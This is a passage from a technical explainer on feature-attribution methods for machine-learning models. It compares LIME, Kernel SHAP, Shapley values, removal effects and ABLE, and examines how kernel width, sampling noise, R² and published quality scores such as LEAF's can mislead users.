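If a feature's weight changes sign as the kernel width changes, as fever's does between 25 and 50, this indicates an interaction or, for numerical inputs, possibly a curved effect. The user then has to decide whether they want an explanation of the note as it stands or of an average over many shortened notes. The rash has a positive weight at all three widths, so its weight must have another cause. At a width of 50, fever's attribution almost equals its Shapley value, but the rash still gets 0.52, so agreement on one feature doesn't validate the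 others. If all coefficients shrink towards zero as the kernel narrows, the penalty is probably the cause.

The next check is to repeat the original run with new random seeds. At the default width with 5,000 masks, fever's attribution has a standard error of about 0.07, so it comes out positive in roughly one run in 25, which is the wrong sign for this setting. Quadrupling the number of masks halves the standard error. If the results vary a lot even with many masks, the kernel may be so narrow that only a few masks count.

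The standard error of the rash's attribution is about 0.05, so the attribution is clearly positive in practically every run. Repeating the run reveals sampling noise but not errors that the settings cause every time.

LEAF's measure of stability, reiteration similarity, compares the sets of features selected in repeated runs. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features in both explanations by the number in at least one of them, then averages over all pairs. It ignores the coefficients, so in the four-word example, where every run selects all four words, the score is a perfect 1 even when the coefficient of "fever" changes sign. A user should therefore also record how each coefficient varies across runs.

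Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 inputs, for six types of classifier and four data sets. On the data set with 10 features, SHAP used every mask and gave the same explanation each time. On those with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample masks, and the features it selected varied between runs, as LIME's did. They conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. Kernel SHAP's explanations can satisfy local accuracy and still vary between runs when the sample of masks is small.

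### Compare with removal effects and Shapley values

The last two rows of the table help distinguish faults in an explanation from differences in what its values mean. For fatigue, the removal effect and the Shapley value are both 2, and for the rash both are 0. LIME instead gives 2.62 and 0.62, which points to a fault in the weighting. For fever, the removal effect is −3 and the Shapley value is 1. LIME's −0.13 lies between them, so it may be a different average of the same contributions.

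Two such numbers can also agree by coincidence, because the Shapley value is an average. If all masked outputs are available, a reader can check whether the feature contributes the same amount in every set. The word "fatigue" does, so the reader can safely say that it adds 2 points.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and stand-ins, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a longer run. A study should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods pass all these checks. Even then, neither method is necessarily wrong. For example, the removal effect and the Shapley value of fever pass all the checks and still differ by 4 points.

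### What a high R² establishes

LIME's software reports the surrogate's kernel-weighted $R^2$. A value of 1 over all masks is strong evidence for the explanation, because it means the model has no interactions among these features and the choice of kernel doesn't affect the fit.

An $R^2$ slightly below 1 guarantees much less. At the default width, the exact fit to the four-word note has an $R^2$ of 0.35. If fatigue added 20 points instead of 2, the $R^2$ would rise to 0.97, because most of the variation in the output would come from a word with a linear effect. But the errors on the masks would be the same. The rash would still get 0.62 and fever −0.13, and the local prediction gap would still be 1.84.

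This fit can have a high $R^2$ and still leave a large gap at the input, because the full note has only about 0.05% of the total weight. A low $R^2$ doesn't prove the attributions wrong, since the evenly weighted fit to the sickness score had an $R^2$ of only 0.11 even though its attributions equal the Shapley values. The low value indicates that interactions are strong and that the choice of weighting matters.

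For classifiers, a surrogate can also agree with the model on every nearby input and still be wrong about what would change the decision. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an input far from the boundary between two classes. All its neighbours belong to the same class, so many surrogates classify them perfectly, including some whose boundary runs in the wrong direction.

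Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE, searches directly for the model's decision boundary. It makes small changes to points near the input until the model's label flips, then makes further small changes until it flips back. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points on either side of the boundary. In tests on 18 neural networks, it had the highest fidelity in 16 cases, although Khadka and colleagues entered four variants, which gave it more chances to come first. ABLE suits someone who wants to know what separates approval from rejection. It does not divide the output among the features, so high fidelity is not evidence that ABLE satisfies local accuracy.

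### What published quality scores measure

Many evaluations score an explanation by removing features and measuring how the output changes. The result depends on whether the explanation method measures the same thing as the score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, on 32 data sets. One of its scores, the faithfulness estimate, measures how well the attributions correlate with the changes in output when features are removed.

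Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the method works much like the score itself, which can inflate the correlation. Kernel SHAP's scores were mostly positive but lower, and LIME's varied the most.

The four-word note shows how misleading such a ranking can be. If we remove one word at a time, the removal effects correlate perfectly with the changes in output, since they are the same numbers. Default LIME's attributions have a correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.33 for the Shapley values, even though LIME credits a word that the model ignores. LIME scores higher because its kernel gives more weight to notes with few words missing.

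Pereira and colleagues also measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. LIME was generally the steadiest. On correctly classified inputs, for models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, its average change was 0.18, compared with 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. But both methods used only 200 samples per explanation, and one data set had 1,776 features, far too many for 200 samples to determine their coefficients. Part of Kernel SHAP's instability is therefore probably sampling noise. LIME's steadiness may not be an advantage either, because the study used a narrow kernel with a ridge penalty, which together can keep the coefficients near zero.

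LEAF's local fidelity has a similar bias, as Amparore and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures how well the surrogate agrees with the model on altered inputs like those LIME uses for its fit. In the caffeine example, LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. To compute SHAP's score, LEAF turns each Shapley value into a slope by dividing it by the feature's distance from its average. Shapley values are not slopes, so a low score is weak evidence that they divide the output incorrectly. The conversion also needs an adjusted intercept, because the printed formula matches the model at the input only if the features' averages are zero.

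Another LEAF measure, prescriptivity, tests whether an explanation shows how to change the model's prediction. It moves the input to the nearest point where the surrogate's output is 0.5 and checks how close the model's own output is to 0.5 there. For a fictional patient with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, changing three features brought the model's output to about 0.49. Amparore and colleagues chose this patient because the changes worked. For neural networks and some other classifiers, such changes often did not work. Even when they change the prediction as intended, the patient's actual risk may stay the same.

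Evaluations of LIME's variants are hard to compare. Knab and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating these variants, and about half of those in their survey had no available code. New variants are therefore often compared only with the original LIME, or with the few others that have published code. The survey's list of desirable properties also uses "consistency" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations, and "completeness" to mean that the explanation captures the model's full behaviour. A paper can report good results on both without having tested local accuracy or Lundberg and Lee's version of consistency.

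### Which method for which question

Users who know which question they need answered can skip any score that measures something else. The table lists common questions, a suitable method for each, and the property to require.

| Question | Method | Property to insist on |
|---|---|---|
| How does this output divide among the features? | Shapley values, exact if there are 12 features or fewer | Both halves of local accuracy, and consistency |
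| What happens if this one feature is absent? | Two model runs, with and without it | A realistic stand-in value |
| Did the model's response to a feature grow between versions? | Shapley values or evenly weighted masks, with the same masks and settings for both versions | Consistency |
| Which features deserve a closer look? | LIME with a wide kernel, or evenly weighted masks | A ranking that holds across seeds and widths, with ignored features near zero |
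| Would a slightly higher value raise the output? | Model runs at nearby values | The correct sign close to the input |
| What would change the decision? | A search for small changes that flip the label, such as ABLE's | Confirmation by the model itself, not only by the surrogate |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Runs that change only this feature, with many settings of the others | Coverage of enough settings, since contributions can cancel in an average |
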